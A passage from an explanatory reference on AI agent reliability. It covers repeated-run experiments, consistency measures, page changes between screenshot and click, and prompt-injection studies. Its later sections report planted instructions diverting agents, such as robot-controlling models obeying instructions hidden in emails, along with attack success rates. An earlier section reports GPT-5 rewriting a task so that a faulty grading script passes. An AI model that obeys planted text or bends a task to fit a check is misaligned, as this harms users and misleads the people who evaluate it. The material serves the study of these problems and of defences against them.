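This limits what one can conclude from Zhao's own analysis of METR's repeated runs. None of the estimates that count as formal evidence clearly indicated a falling hazard. They indicated a rising hazard for all five of the strongest models in METR's older release, and for three of the five models that allowed the same test in the newer one. That pattern disappeared in the newer release when Zhao kept only tasks that METR had timed with real people. Where the pattern holds, it may mean that agents become more likely to fail as they go on, or that longer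 tasks are harder for them from the start. A benchmark could distinguish these explanations by using tasks that share their opening steps and recording whether each run is still correct at fixed checkpoints.

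## Experiments that run the same task many times

The simplest way to measure how much an agent's behaviour varies is to reset the computer and give the agent the same task again. In April 2026 Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues did this with desktop tasks from OSWorld. One strong agent, GPT-5 running in the Agent S3 harness, attempted each task ten times. It solved about 78 per cent of the tasks at least once and about 36 per cent every time.

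The agent never solved 22 per cent of the tasks, and it solved another 42 per cent in some runs but not in others. Someone who saw it succeed at a task with mixed results could easily have seen it fail the same task the next day.

Even so, 36 per cent is high for an agent that succeeded 57.6 per cent of the time in a separate set of three runs per task. If all tasks were equally hard for it, it would have solved only 0.4 per cent of them ten times in a row.

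To find out where the uncertainty comes from, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues changed one condition at a time and ran each task three times per condition. They then compared pass^3, the share of tasks that an agent solves in all three runs. Some tasks will enter or leave this group by luck alone, so the researchers used McNemar's test, which sets the tasks that enter the group (gains) against those that leave it (losses):

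(gains − losses)² / (gains + losses)

If the change had no real effect, a result above 3.84 would come up less than one time in twenty. The result is 10 with 30 gains and 10 losses, but only 2 with 110 gains and 90 losses, although the net gain is 20 tasks in both cases.

### Steady averages, unsteady tasks

Repeating a whole test often gives nearly the same average, which can hide changes in the results of individual tasks. In *ComponentBench* (2026), a test of how computer-use agents handle individual parts of an interface, researchers gave four small models from Google and OpenAI the same 278 tasks. They ran each model twice from the screen image alone and twice with browser tools. The average pass rate never differed by more than 1.4 percentage points between two runs of the same kind. GPT-5 mini, working from the image, passed 52.5 per cent of tasks both times, but 24 tasks went from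 pass to fail and another 24 went from fail to pass.

*AgentLens* (2026) found the same pattern with a coding agent. Over five repeats, the agent's overall quality score had a standard deviation of less than one point on a 100-point scale. It passed 15 of the 32 test cases every time, failed one every time, and had varying results on the other 16.

Averages become this stable only when there are enough tasks to average over. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) tested many agent configurations on just four scientific tasks. Differences between configurations explained 46.1 per cent of the variance in scores, and the other 53.9 per cent came from differences between repeated runs of the same configuration. A company that compares two models on several hundred tasks can therefore put some trust in the ranking, but a user with a single task learns much less from the same results.

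### Removing randomness from the model's output

If random sampling caused most of the variation, switching it off should make an agent reliable. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues tested this by setting the temperature to zero and using slower arithmetic that gives the same result at any batch size. They used three smaller open models, which allow that degree of control. In a further condition, the model first wrote a numbered plan from the instruction and the opening screenshot, then received the same plan in every run.

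Each cell gives the success rate for a single run, then pass^3, in per cent.

| Model | Ordinary sampling | Deterministic output | Deterministic output and fixed plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 32.9 / 22.2 | 29.3 / 16.6 | 31.3 / 21.9 |
| OpenCUA | 22.6 / 12.5 | 25.9 / 18.0 | 26.2 / 18.8 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 25.3 / 15.2 | 29.0 / 20.5 | 26.4 / 16.9 |

Always taking the most likely token raised pass^3 for OpenCUA and UI-TARS and lowered it for Qwen, and all three changes were statistically significant. More than half of each change matches a change in the single-run success rate, so deterministic output mainly affected how well the models did the tasks and had a smaller effect on how consistently they succeeded.

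None of the models became fully reliable. The gap between the two figures in a cell shows roughly how many tasks still succeeded in some runs and failed in others. A task solved once in three runs adds a third of a task to the gap, and a task solved twice adds two thirds. OpenCUA's gap of 7.9 points under deterministic output therefore means that between 12 and 24 per cent of tasks still had mixed results, compared with 15 to 30 per cent under ordinary sampling.

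With the model's output fixed in this way, two runs can end differently only if the agent received different observations, perhaps because a page loaded more slowly or a website had changed. The runs still varied nearly as much as before, and this variation must have come from the computer and the internet.

With the fixed plan, Qwen returned to about its starting level, OpenCUA ended only slightly above its own, and UI-TARS lost most of its gain. This is not very surprising, since a plan written from the first screenshot has to be based on guesses about what each menu contains. The prompt also let the agent adapt the plan to the screen, so the condition fixed what the agent set out to do more than the exact clicks it made.

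Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues suggest that randomness helps an agent adapt to small differences on the screen, so removing it makes the agent brittle. That could explain Qwen's losses, but not the gains of the other two. The researchers didn't test how deterministic agents cope with an altered screen.

### A different wallpaper

Three stronger models were also tested under ordinary sampling, on a standard desktop and two altered versions of it. Both altered versions had a different cursor size, dock position, icons and time zone, and one also had different wallpaper. None of these changes affected how the applications worked or what counted as a correct result. Three runs on the standard desktop were then compared with a set of three runs, one on each desktop.

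Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 61.2 per cent of tasks in all three runs on the standard desktop and 55.7 per cent when the desktop varied, a significant drop. GPT-5 fell from 45.4 to 41.6 per cent, which could be chance. Kimi K2.5 hardly changed, at 35.7 and 35.5 per cent. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues point out that Kimi was already so inconsistent on the standard desktop that varying it could not make the model much less consistent.

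These three effects are modest, and only one is clearly real. But an agent's users will have different desktops, so the rate of repeated success measured on one standard machine is probably a little higher than they would see.

### Clearer instructions

Rewriting the requests had a much larger effect. Many OSWorld instructions can be read in more than one way, but the grading script accepts only one reading. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues gave GPT-5 each instruction with its grading script and had it add the missing details in ordinary language, without turning the request into a list of steps.

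One original instruction is to add an entry for the AI researcher Yann LeCun, from Google Scholar, to an existing spreadsheet. The clarified version gives the profile's address and the file's location, lists the six columns in order, and specifies which of several possible figures to use. The success rate rose from 0 to 100 per cent.

The table below gives the results for clarified instructions and for two kinds of feedback after a failed attempt. Each cell holds the single-run rate and pass^3, in per cent.

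| Model | Original instruction | Clarified instruction | Told only that it failed | Told what was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 57.6 / 45.4 | 68.1 / 57.6 | 64.5 / 55.7 | 73.0 / 63.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.2 / 61.2 | 73.1 / 67.3 | 73.2 / 66.8 | 77.4 / 70.6 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 50.8 / 35.7 | 55.5 / 38.2 | 62.3 / 49.6 | 72.7 / 63.4 |

Clarification raised GPT-5's pass^3 by 12.2 percentage points and Claude's by 6.1. Kimi's rose by 2.5, which is not significant, although Kimi succeeded in more runs overall.

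Ambiguity explains only part of this. The experiment partly imitates a user who spells everything out, since a person who knows what they want can supply the same kind of detail as the grading script. But some of the scripts were wrong. One instruction asks for the addresses of five self-service machines in Shenzhen, and its script accepts only a document with exactly three pieces of text. GPT-5 changed "5" to "three" in the instruction, which no user who wanted five addresses would do, and the agent went from succeeding in none of three runs to succeeding in all three. Its results on this task had also been consistent before the change, because it had failed every time.

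GPT-5 made other mistakes when rewriting the instructions. It misread the name of one grading function and asked for an image to be darker when the user had wanted it brighter. In another task, it included the web address that the agent was supposed to find. The researchers compared results before and after clarification, reviewed by hand the tasks whose results had changed a lot, and corrected 25 of the 361 instructions. Clarification had made 20 of these tasks impossible and five trivial. Smaller distortions may remain, so the gain is best treated as an upper limit on what careful wording could achieve on these tasks.

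### Feedback after a failed attempt

Some ambiguities become clear only after the agent has acted on the wrong reading. For the last two columns of the table, the researchers checked each attempt with the grading script and let the agent retry a failed task up to five times. In one condition the agent learned only that the task was not complete, while in the other a language model playing the user described what was wrong.

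In one example, the instruction was to make Times New Roman the default font. GPT-5 changed the default style of the open document, which is a fair reading, but the script required a new default for all future documents. After one comment from the simulated user, GPT-5 found the right menu. In another example, Kimi was asked to add a "note" to a slide. It attached a comment, but the script required speaker notes. Kimi also succeeded on the second attempt.

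Specific feedback beat the bare message for every model, and by nearly 14 points of pass^3 for Kimi. But the figures make the method look better than it is. A run with five retries counts as a success if any attempt succeeds, so the figures partly reflect the extra attempts. The agent also gets another try only because a grading script detected the failure, and an agent that files expenses for a real company has no such script. The simulated user also gave more precise feedback than most people could give about their own computer. When Claude turned off the wrong setting for a screen that dims when inactive, the feedback named the exact system key and the value it should have.

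GPT-5 and Claude did slightly better with one attempt at a clarified request than with up to five blind retries at the vague one. Kimi did much better with the retries than with the single clarified attempt.

### Plans drawn from earlier runs

Even when the request is clear, an agent may choose a different strategy each time, and some strategies are more fragile than others. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues therefore started from the clarified instructions and had a model compare the successful and failed runs of each task. The model wrote advice on what to do and what to avoid, usually with a step-by-step plan, and the agent was given this advice for its next three runs. They then repeated the process once. Tasks that the agent had already solved in all three runs got no advice.

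| Model | Pass^3 before any advice | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 57.6 | 61.8 | 65.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 67.3 | 63.2 | 66.2 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 38.2 | 43.5 | 42.4 |

GPT-5 improved steadily, and its gain after two rounds was significant. Kimi's gain was significant only after the first round. Claude got significantly worse and then recovered most of the loss. The researchers guess that Claude often works by writing code, which changes files without changing much on the screen. The model that wrote the advice relied on descriptions of changes between screenshots, so it would have missed much of what Claude did.

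The advice came from runs that the researchers had sorted into successes and failures using the true outcomes. An office that runs the same job every morning could do the same if somebody checks the results, and learning from earlier runs then looks more promising than writing a plan before the first one. Without the true outcomes, the agent would have to judge its own runs, and the experiment does not show how well that would work.

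Even with clarified instructions and two rounds of advice, GPT-5 failed at least once in three runs on about a third of the tasks.

### Which part of the route varies

A success score doesn't show whether two runs took the same route. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) compared the routes directly. Six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta attempted 19 office tasks ten times each, for a total of 1,140 runs. The agents called tools such as email, calendars and contacts instead of operating a screen. The tools were simulations that always gave the same answer to the same call, so all the variation came from the models. In the deterministic experiment on OSWorld, by contrast, all the variation came from outside the model.

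Yagubyan measured how similar runs were in the order of the tools they used and in the values they passed to those tools, such as names, dates and search terms. To compare order, Yagubyan counted the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one run's list of tool names into another's, divided that count by the length of the longer list, and subtracted the result from 1. To compare values, Yagubyan divided the number of values that two calls shared by the number of distinct values across both. Averaged over pairs of runs, similarity was 0.87 for order and 0.69 for values.

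The agents thus tended to call the same tools in the same order but with different settings. Part of the gap between the tool and value scores comes from how they are calculated. Two lists of four tools that differ in one place score 0.75, while two calls with four settings each that differ in one value score 0.6, because they share three of five distinct settings. When two runs call different tools at the same step, that step also scores zero for values.

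When two runs diverged, they did so within the first two steps 60 per cent of the time. But runs took only about two tool calls on the easy tasks and three on the hard ones, so the first two steps made up most of a typical run. The result doesn't show whether agents also diverge early in a task that takes fifty clicks.

Only differences in the order of tools were associated with failure. Yagubyan split the model-task pairs into two halves by how similar the order was across the ten runs. The more consistent half succeeded in 90.2 per cent of runs, compared with 61.2 per cent for the other half. Differences in values had no clear relation to success, and many were harmless, such as "Alice" in one run and "alice" in another.

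Values still matter, since one wrong value is enough to file a hotel receipt under 3 April instead of 4 March. The link with tool order also comes partly from the grading, because a run had to call every required tool to count as correct, while any sensible wording in an email was accepted. Hard tasks may well cause both varied routes and failures. Even so, disagreement between runs may be a warning sign of failure.

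The four deliberately vague tasks, such as "Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow", gave the least consistent runs. Their values scored 0.52, compared with 0.72 for the other tasks, a bigger effect than the choice of model had. Yagubyan found that vague requests matter a good deal, and so did Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues, using quite different methods.

### A score for consistency

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University (2026) asked whether agents have become more reliable as they have become more capable. They tested 15 models released between March 2024 and May 2026 on the 165 validation tasks of GAIA, which require web browsing and work with files, and on 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, leaving out 24 others that contained errors. They planned to run each task five times, at temperature zero where the provider allows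 it.

Their main measure of repeatability is outcome consistency:

C = (1/T) Σₜ (2pₜ − 1)²

T is the number of tasks and pₜ is the share of runs in which the agent solved task t. The expression 2pₜ − 1 is 1 when the agent always succeeds, −1 when it always fails, and 0 when it succeeds in half the runs. Squaring it gives both extremes a score of 1. In five runs, a task scores 1 with five successes or none, 0.36 with four or one, and 0.04 with three or two. C therefore measures how consistently an agent gets the same result on a task, whether that result is success or failure.

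The score depends on the number of runs. An agent with an even chance of success on every task should score 0, but agents often look more consistent than they are when there are only a few runs. On average, this agent would score 0.33 with three runs and 0.2 with five.

Princeton publishes the results on its *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* website. The first two columns of figures below come from the site's τ-bench pages for Claude 3 Haiku, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5.

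| Model | Released | Success rate | Outcome consistency | Tasks with mixed results, of 26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | 20.5% | 0.761 | 7 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 60.3% | 0.795 | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 79.5% | 0.829 | 5 |

The last column can be calculated from the other two, assuming three runs per task. The tracker's figures for these models fit three runs exactly, but not the five that the paper describes. For example, 79.5 per cent is 62 of 78 runs, but no whole number out of 130 gives that percentage. With three runs, any task with mixed results scores 1/9, so the number of such tasks can be calculated from the total.

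Over two years the success rate nearly quadrupled, while the number of tasks with mixed results fell from seven to five. This fits the group's conclusion that 24 months of progress in capability brought only small gains in reliability, but a difference of two tasks is far too small to establish a trend. Claude 3 Haiku scores well on consistency because it fails most tasks, and usually the same ones.

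Rabanser and colleagues found moderate gains in overall reliability on τ-bench but barely any on GAIA, which has six times as many tasks. Their overall score averages consistency, robustness and how well an agent's stated confidence matches its results. Consistency covers the route and resources used as well as the outcome. The tracker's summary page lists GPT-5.5's overall score as 0.84 on τ-bench and 0.61 on GAIA. The GAIA score is probably lower because the agent has to work on the open web, whereas τ-bench offers a short list of tools. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, which the group attributes to larger models knowing more ways to solve a task.

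Across the 15 models, agents used much the same mix of actions from run to run but varied the order. On τ-bench, GPT-5.5 scored 0.88 for consistency in the mix and 0.82 for consistency in the order. Together with Yagubyan's figures, this suggests that the kinds of action an agent takes are easiest to predict, followed by their order and then the details of each action. This comparison is loose because the measures differ.

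### Rephrased requests, faults and new formats

Rabanser and colleagues also repeated the tasks under slightly worse conditions. They made about a fifth of tool calls fail, with timeouts and error messages. They changed the names and formats in which tools returned data. They also had GPT-4o rewrite each request five times the way people type, with abbreviations, missing capitals and the occasional typo. For each change, they divided the new success rate by the old one and capped the result at 1.

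Most models coped well with faults and new formats. On τ-bench, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 both scored 1.00 for faults, and they scored 0.89 and 0.92 for formats. The models differed more on rephrased requests, where GPT-5.2 scored 0.87 and GPT-5.5 scored 1.00. Rephrasing caused pronounced drops for several models on GAIA, where a slightly different reading of the question can start an entirely different web search. τ-bench leaves an agent few ways to go wrong.

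An agent can handle a broken tool and still misread a casually typed request, because a tool fault usually comes with an error message that the agent can react to, and a misreading doesn't.

One measure, how often agents broke rules, improved a great deal. GPT-4o checked the τ-bench runs for broken rules, such as refunds of the wrong amount or changes the customer hadn't asked for, which are close to what this reference calls side effects. Claude 3 Haiku broke no rules on 36 per cent of tasks, and GPT-5.5 broke none on 94 per cent. Wrong amounts were the most common problem for all models. GPT-4o is an older model and will have made mistakes, but the change is too large for them to explain. Agents can evidently become much less likely to do something they shouldn't while remaining about as erratic in whether they finish the task.

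### Would better models settle the matter?

An agent that always succeeds is consistent by definition, so one might expect agents to become reliable as they become more capable, and see no need to measure reliability separately.

Rabanser and colleagues accept this for perfect agents, but reply that no agent is close to perfect on realistic tasks and that researchers keep writing harder tests. Two imperfect agents with the same success rate can differ in how consistent they are, and an owner can learn which tasks not to give an agent only if it is consistent.

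Data from newer models support them. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 507 business tasks, such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim, and ran each task 20 times. The agents used tools instead of a screen and talked to a simulated customer. A run passed only if the final records were right and nothing else had changed.

Claude Opus 5 had the highest success rate, 66.5 per cent, and solved 47.5 per cent of tasks in all 20 runs. Kimi-K3 succeeded 57.4 per cent of the time and solved 17.6 per cent of tasks in every run. A smaller open model, Qwen3.8-27B, solved 89.4 per cent of tasks at least once and only 10.9 per cent in every run.

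The published results also allow a comparison of models with equal success rates. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) describes an evaluation as two draws, first of a task and then of a run on that task. The variance of a single pass-or-fail result splits accordingly:

p(1 − p) = V + W

Here p is the overall success rate, V is the variance of success rates between tasks, and W is the average variance between runs of the same task. Li and colleagues give the standard error of each model's average over the 507 tasks. Squaring it and multiplying by 507 gives V, and subtracting V from p(1 − p) gives W. Outcome consistency, as Rabanser and colleagues define it, equals 1 − 4W.

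| Model | Success rate | Standard error, in points | V | W | Outcome consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 1.91 | 0.185 | 0.038 | 0.85 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 1.63 | 0.135 | 0.092 | 0.63 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 2.03 | 0.209 | 0.034 | 0.86 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 1.55 | 0.122 | 0.123 | 0.51 |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 succeed about equally often, but differences between runs of the same task account for half of the variance in Kimi-K3's results and only a seventh of the variance in GPT-6 Astra's. Watching GPT-6 Astra attempt a task once therefore gives a good idea of what will happen next time, while watching Kimi-K3 once is much less informative. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 also succeed about equally often but differ in how much their results vary between runs.

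The table also gives some reason to doubt that reliability has stalled. GPT-6 Astra succeeds less often on this test than its predecessor, GPT-5.4, but is considerably more consistent. Two models on one benchmark are limited evidence, and some of the variation comes from the simulated customer. Still, the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI seem more predictable from run to run than their success rates alone would suggest.

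### Other results from autumn 2026

The gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding every time is still easy to see on small sets of tasks. In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026), Claude Opus 5 attempted 17 engineering tasks five times each. It had a 96.5 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in three runs and a 77.1 per cent chance of succeeding in all three.

Some failures repeat on every attempt. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) tests analytical work in which the agent must decide whether to go ahead, divert or stop. On the tasks where the agent should divert, 11 of 13 agents failed to solve any task in all three attempts. On the tasks where it should stop, GPT-6 Astra's pass^3 equalled its pass@3, which means it solved each task either in all three attempts or in none.

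There is less evidence on the newest models operating an actual interface. In *EnvOS* (2026), computer-use agents worked through ten variants of a task in which something they relied on went out of date without notice. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in all ten. Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded in only one, mostly acting on the outdated version, but succeeded in nine after the researchers added a panel to the interface. Running ten variants is not quite the same as repeating one task, but the results suggest that a change to the interface can matter more than chance differences between runs.

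### How far repetition can go

Repeated runs are useful for ranking causes because everything except one condition stays roughly the same. For GPT-5 on OSWorld, clearer wording changed pass^3 by 12.2 points, two rounds of advice by another 7.5, and the altered desktops by 3.8. Clarifying the request is therefore a good first step for someone who wants steadier results from such an agent.

Repeated runs are bad at finding rare events. The experiments above used between two and 20 runs, and even ten successes in ten runs are consistent with a failure rate of up to 26 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. In general, n runs without a failure rule out only rates above about 3/n. Showing that an agent deletes the wrong file less than once in a thousand runs therefore takes about 3,000 runs of that task without the error, and somebody has to check the files after each one.

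Tasks on live websites are hard to repeat under the same conditions. Researchers can restore a virtual computer to its starting state, but they can't reset Google Scholar, where Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues' agents sometimes ran into CAPTCHAs and login pages. Runs made in the same week will all use that week's version of the site. Yagubyan avoided the problem by using tools that respond the same way every time, but warns that this may make agents look more consistent than they would be in use.

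The results also go out of date quickly. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues tested their remedies on GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi K2.5, and advice from earlier runs helped two of the models but made the third perform worse. A developer who moves to GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 would have to repeat the experiment to learn which remedies still work.

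## Experiments that change what the agent reads

Changing one condition at a time can also show how an agent responds to what it reads. The altered desktops and rephrased requests were mild examples. In other experiments, researchers change the screen just before a click takes effect, put misleading text on a page, or rewrite the record of what the agent has already done.

### When the screen changes before the click

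An agent chooses its action from a screenshot, but the action applies to whatever is on the screen when it is carried out. Xu (2026), in *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*, measured the gap between screenshot and action for Claude Opus 4.6 on ten OSWorld tasks and found that it averaged 6.5 seconds and ranged from 3.2 to 13.2 seconds. The gap can't be shorter than the time the model takes to answer, which Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, estimated at 10 to 15 seconds for a browser agent in their tests.

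Suppose a user asks an agent to buy a plane ticket for $600 or less. The page shows $500, and the agent decides to buy. While the model is still writing its answer, the price rises to $700. The button hasn't moved, so the click works, and the agent buys a ticket over the user's limit. The trace shows an accurate screenshot followed by a sensible decision, so someone who reads only the trace would find nothing wrong.

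Sometimes the situation changes before the agent acts. Jiang and colleagues give the example of the Forbes homepage, where an advertisement can load late and cover the spot the agent was about to click, so the click opens the advertisement. A login code can also expire while the agent is deciding what to do with it. If the agent requests a new code and takes just as long again, it may never log in.

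Security engineers call this a "time of check to time of use" problem. The name comes from programs that check a file and open it a moment later, by which time somebody may have swapped it. Jiang and colleagues define the browser version as follows. Let Bind(a, s) be the element or value that action a refers to when the page is in state s. If s is the state in the screenshot and s′ is the state when the action lands, the agent is exposed whenever

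Bind(a, s) ≠ Bind(a, s′)

The risk depends on how often pages change. Suppose something relevant changes at random once a minute on average (an invented rate). The chance of a change during a 6.5-second gap is 1 − exp(−6.5/60), or about 10 per cent. Over 20 clicks, the chance of a change during at least one gap is about 89 per cent. If the harness carries out several actions from one screenshot, the gap is longer for the later actions than for the first.

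### Ten agents on changing web pages

Jiang and colleagues built nine web pages that change on a fixed schedule while the agent is deciding, and added five tasks on live sites such as eBay and Yahoo Finance. They ran ten open-source agents on all fourteen.

| What changes | Examples | Cases | Seven agents that click at coordinates | Three agents that click on page elements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
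| Layout | A pop-up covers a link; a carousel moves on | 5 | Went wrong in all 5 | Went wrong in none |
| Values | A price rises; an item sells out | 7 | Went wrong in all 7 | Went wrong in all 7 |
| Time limits | A login code expires | 2 | Went wrong in both | Went wrong in both |

References to page elements still work when the layout changes. If the element has disappeared, the click usually fails, which gives the agent a chance to notice. But references don't help when the button stays in place and the price beside it changes. One of the ten agents, Midscene, reads the structure of the page but clicks at coordinates, and it went wrong in every case. So for layout changes, how the harness delivers a click matters more than how it presents the page.

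The results are all-or-nothing because the experiments were designed to change the page at the worst moment. They show what happens when a page changes between the agent's observation and its action, but give little indication of how often this happens in ordinary use. Some cases also set a strict standard for failure. On Yahoo Finance, an agent failed if it reported a share price that had changed since it looked, a mistake that a person reading the price out over the phone could easily make.

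### Looking again just before acting

An obvious remedy is to have the harness check the screen again immediately before it acts. Jiang and colleagues added such a check to OpenAI's sample agent. While the model is deciding, the browser records changes to the page's elements, text and layout. If it records any, the harness cancels the action and alerts the user.

Without the check, the agent went wrong in all 14 cases. Warning it about page updates in its instructions made no difference, because the model can't react to a change that comes after its last screenshot. With the check, the agent never went wrong in ten runs of each case, and each turn took less than 0.05 seconds longer.

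It leaves a gap of about 0.13 seconds between the final check and the click. At the invented rate of one change a minute, that lowers the chance of a change during the gap from 10 per cent to 0.2 per cent. Jiang and colleagues also tested a page designed to change within this gap. It did so in two of 1,000 trials when it always changed at the same time, and in three of 1,000 when it changed at a random time between 10 and 15 seconds. Their simple model, which assumes that planning time is equally likely to fall anywhere in that range, would predict up to 26 in 1,000 (0.13/5). Real planning times probably varied more than the model assumes.

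The perfect score should be read with some caution, because it counts wrong actions, not finished tasks. An agent that refused to act on any changing page would score just as well. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that harmless changes, such as a refreshed advertisement, can stop the agent needlessly. When a login code expires, cancelling the action still leaves the agent logged out.

Xu tested the same idea on a whole desktop. One second after each screenshot, a program already running on the computer changed the screen. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the click went to the wrong place.

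| Change | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-4o | Qwen3.6-plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| A window covers the whole screen | 66.7 | 100 | 100 |
| A small window covers the button | 100 | 57.8 | 0 |
| An invisible layer covers the web page | 100 | 91.1 | 100 |

Qwen's result was zero because its clicks missed the small window, not because it was cautious. Xu had placed the window where Claude usually clicks, and Qwen aimed 5 to 20 pixels below the window's lower edge. GPT-4o also tended to click lower, so it often missed.

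Xu's check takes a second screenshot just before the click and compares it with the first, especially around the target. It also looks for new windows with suspicious titles. It caught every visible change except one, which it missed because the run was so slow that the window had already closed by itself. It caught almost none of the invisible changes, because the two screenshots looked the same. Xu proposes also checking the page's underlying structure, but a check inside the browser can't replace the screenshot comparison because it doesn't detect other programs' windows.

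Xu saw no false alarms in 30 ordinary runs, but with so few runs the true rate could still be as high as about 10 per cent. The runs also took place on a clean desktop with little else going on. The check cancels an action if more than 0.2 per cent of the pixels away from the target change noticeably, which is an area about 64 pixels square on a 1920 by 1080 screen. A new-mail notification would exceed that, so the check might often stop the agent on a busy office computer.

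Jiang and colleagues suggest that browsers could close the gap completely by accepting a click together with a condition, such as "only if this is still the same button". The browser would check the condition and click in a single step. No current browser offers this to agents in general.

### Pop-ups and planted instructions

In the timing experiments, the agent reasons correctly about an outdated screen. It can also go wrong on a current screen if something there distracts it from the task. Jiang and colleagues cite earlier work by Zhang, Yu and Yang (2025), in which pop-ups led agents to make clicks that their users hadn't wanted.

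Xu's experiment included two milder pop-ups, each tested in 45 runs with Claude Opus 4.6. A banner in the corner of the screen caused no wrong clicks. A warning box in the centre caused none either, but the agent never finished the task, and in most runs it reported that it couldn't proceed. A pop-up can therefore stop an agent from finishing its task without causing any side effects.

Planted instructions are a more serious problem. An ordinary program treats the text of an email as data and won't execute it as a command unless the program has a bug. A language model receives the user's request, the harness's rules and the contents of the page as one stream of tokens. Markers separate these parts, and developers train models to give the user's words priority, but training doesn't guarantee that a model will follow the markers.

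A model can't ignore every instruction it finds on a page. In the hotel receipt example, the agent can't complete the task unless it follows the red note telling it to use YYYY-MM-DD. If the note told the agent to send the receipt to an unfamiliar address, the agent should ignore it. Both notes look alike on the screen, so the model has to judge which one serves the user's request.

Anthropic's *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use* describes prompt injection as unsolved, though it also reports that Claude Opus 4.5 was much more robust to it than earlier models. OpenAI has called prompt injection an open challenge for its Atlas browser.

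### How often planted instructions succeed

An attack's success rate depends on how many attempts the attacker gets. VentureBeat reported that the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 gives figures for one attempt and for 200. For later Claude models, The Decoder gives results from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, measured after 15 attempts on a general test by the security company Gray Swan.

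| Model | Test | Attempts | Success rate of planted instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a screen, no safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a screen, no safeguards | 200 | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a screen, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Restricted coding environment | 200 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan | 15 | 5.5% |
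| Claude Fable 5 | Gray Swan | 15 | 2.8% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Gray Swan | 15 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan | 15 | 2.0% |

If each attempt on Opus 4.6 had an independent 17.8 per cent chance of succeeding, the chance of at least one success would reach 78.6 per cent within eight attempts. It actually took 200, which suggests that some situations are much harder to exploit than others, just as some tasks are much harder for an agent to complete. The restricted coding environment is an extreme case, because every attempt on the same model failed there.

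The Decoder also reports that planted instructions failed against Opus 5 in all 129 of Anthropic's browser scenarios. If the scenarios were a random sample of what the agent will meet, this would rule out an attack success rate above roughly 2.3 per cent. But attackers choose their pages deliberately and can look for cases the test left out.

In OpenAI's tests, its models resisted instructions planted in content less often than instructions typed into the chat. *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (TechRepublic, 2026) reports a low success rate for attacks made directly in the chat and a higher one for attacks that arrived through tools and outside content. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports OpenAI's October figures, in which GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99 per cent of direct attacks and 97.13 per cent of planted instructions.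 OpenAI describes the stronger GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol.

An independent test of the same model family produced very different results. In *When Coding Agents Get Arms* (November 2026), GPT-6 models controlled robots by writing code. They followed between 82 and 91 per cent of the instructions planted in emails, supplier updates and device software output. They never asked for confirmation first, even when an instruction contradicted what they could observe in the scene.

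These percentages match nine and ten successes out of eleven, so the test probably had few cases of this kind. But chance can't explain a difference between 3 and 80 per cent. The tests differ in their attacks, their tools and what counts as a success. A developer who connects GPT-6 to new equipment with a new harness can't assume that OpenAI's rate will still apply.

Giving the model more time to reason didn't make it safer in the robot test. GPT-6 Astra reached an unsafe state in 72 per cent of all cases at low reasoning effort and 94 per cent at high effort. Those totals include harmful user requests and robustness tests as well as planted instructions. For planted instructions alone, the rate was nearly the same across models and effort levels.

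Open models vary even more. In *IterInject* (2026), an attacker that kept revising its text succeeded in 86 of 248 cases against GLM-5.1 and in 237 of 248 against DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Successful attacks took an average of 6.2 attempts against GLM-5.1 and 1.6 against DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

Where the text appears in a run may also matter. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) placed the same kind of instruction in the result of the first, second, third, fourth or fifth tool call, with 20 trials at each position. GPT-4o-mini, an older small model, followed it in 60, 20, 10, 0 and 0 per cent of trials, respectively. An agent may be harder to divert once it has settled on a course of action, but the normal sequence was three calls long, so the agent may often have finished before it reached the later text.

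### The agent's own mistakes

Most of what an agent reads late in a run is its own earlier output. Sinha and colleagues tested whether mistakes in that output cause further mistakes. They gave a model a list of 100 common words, each with a number between −99 and 99. At every turn the model received a word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. Because the model was given both the list and the words to look up, it needed no outside knowledge and had nothing to plan.

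Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time, but Qwen3-32B, the best of the first group, made at least one mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. The fall in accuracy per step described earlier could have come from the text growing longer or from the mistakes in it.

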